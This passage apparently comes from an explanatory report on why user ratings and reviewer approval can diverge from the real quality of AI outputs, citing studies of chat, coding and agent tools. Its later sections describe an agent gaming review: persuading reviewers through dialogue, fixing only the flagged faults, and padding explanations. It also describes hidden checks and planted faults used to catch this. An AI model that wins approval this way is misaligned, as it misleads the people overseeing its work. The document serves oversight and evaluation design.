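On average, TextDavinci's users got the most letters right and gave the highest helpfulness ratings. TextBabbage's users got the fewest letters right but rated it slightly more helpful than users of Jumbo and Davinci rated those models. On one of the five puzzles, people with TextDavinci rated their assistant as more helpful but solved less of the puzzle. Lee and colleagues suspect that fluent, confident misinformation was partly responsible. Ratings were still somewhat informative, since the highest-rated model in a separate quiz also led to the most correct answers.

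Independent graders can disagree with users for good reasons, but they can also reward the wrong agent if they use the wrong criteria. When people edited summaries by the same four models, they found TextDavinci's the most helpful and changed them least. Other people judged 65% of TextDavinci's summaries consistent with the source, compared with 89% of TextBabbage's. But TextBabbage copied much longer passages from the source, which makes a summary consistent but not necessarily useful.

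Users can also undervalue a useful assistant. Mozannar and colleagues had 243 programmers work without AI or with one of seven models, and used private tests to check whether their code worked. Programmers with CodeLlama-34b took 64 seconds less per task than those without AI, while those with the smaller CodeLlama-7b took 10 seconds more. Yet programmers accepted only 5% of the larger model's automatic suggestions, compared with 9% of the smaller one's, and rated it less helpful (3.3 versus 4.2 out of 10). The time saved with the larger model could be due to chance, and no model significantly increased the number of tasks completed. Programmers may have preferred the smaller model because the larger one gave slow chat replies and irrelevant suggestions.

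Kewenig and colleagues found a clearer case of better results with lower ratings. They had 297 people write two workplace briefs with AI. For the first brief, about half used an interface that asked them to specify their goals and break the task into parts before the AI wrote a draft. Their briefs were 0.29 standard deviations better than the others', but they found the AI less helpful and the work more demanding, and they took 28 minutes instead of 16. Everyone wrote the second brief with the ordinary interface, and the same group's briefs were 0.21 standard deviations better. A company that chose between the interfaces by satisfaction might well have picked the one that produced worse work.

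Ratings from real use raise a further problem, because few people give them. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, asked users of the coding agent OpenHands to rate its work from one to five stars after each request. The 15,000 users rated only about 5% of their 36,000 sessions. The researchers then compared the ratings with benchmark results for seven kinds of task. When Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the changes in the two measures had a correlation of 0.66. Between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, the correlation was −0.18. GPT-5 did better on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for four of the seven kinds of task.

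Each correlation is based on only seven points, and their 95% intervals overlap widely (about −0.2 to 0.9 and −0.8 to 0.7), so the two may not really differ. The benchmark tasks also differed from the users' own tasks, so the disagreement doesn't prove that users approved of faulty code. A benchmark with fully specified tasks may not measure what users need when they work with an agent over several messages.

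Chen and colleagues' method for missing ratings could make the spending report study cheaper. They trained a model to predict ratings from features of each session, such as the user's tone and whether the agent uploaded its code, and then calculated

estimated average = average real rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

where λ is a weight that depends on how good the predictions are. The confidence intervals became about 40% narrower, which would otherwise take nearly three times as many ratings. In the spending report study, a language model could grade every report while the accountants checked a random sample, and the same formula would correct for the model's average error. The sample has to be random for this to work reliably. OpenHands users decided for themselves whether to leave a rating, and those who did had sent more messages.

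### Warning signs without an experiment

A team that cannot run an experiment can still check a random sample of outputs every month, using a method hidden from the agent and its reviewers. The clearest warning sign is an approval rate that rises while the pass rate on these checks stays flat. Suppose approval rises from 60% to 80% over six months and the pass rate stays at 55%. Part of the rise could be harmless if reviewers used to reject good work. But with 80% approved and only 55% correct, at least 25 of every 100 outputs must be both wrong and approved, compared with a minimum of 5 before.

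Colleagues who have not seen the dialogue can review some of the approved work again. If they reject far more of the outputs that took three rounds than of those approved in the first round, the dialogue may have persuaded the original reviewers. The three-round tasks may also have been harder, so the team should compare the rejections with the results of the hidden checks.

The revisions can help separate the two effects. An agent that corrects a fault where the reviewer pointed it out but leaves the same fault elsewhere is responding more to the comment than to the goal. Explanations that grow longer while the files hardly change are another reason to look closely. Shorter comments and quicker approvals may mean that reviewers have got used to the agent, or that the work has improved.

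A team can estimate its false acceptance rate by slipping outputs with known faults into the normal review queue and removing them before anyone uses them. If reviewers approve 12 out of 40, the estimate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 18% to 45%. This estimate is too imprecise to detect a small change from month to month, but it is enough to show that approval alone does not make an output safe to use.
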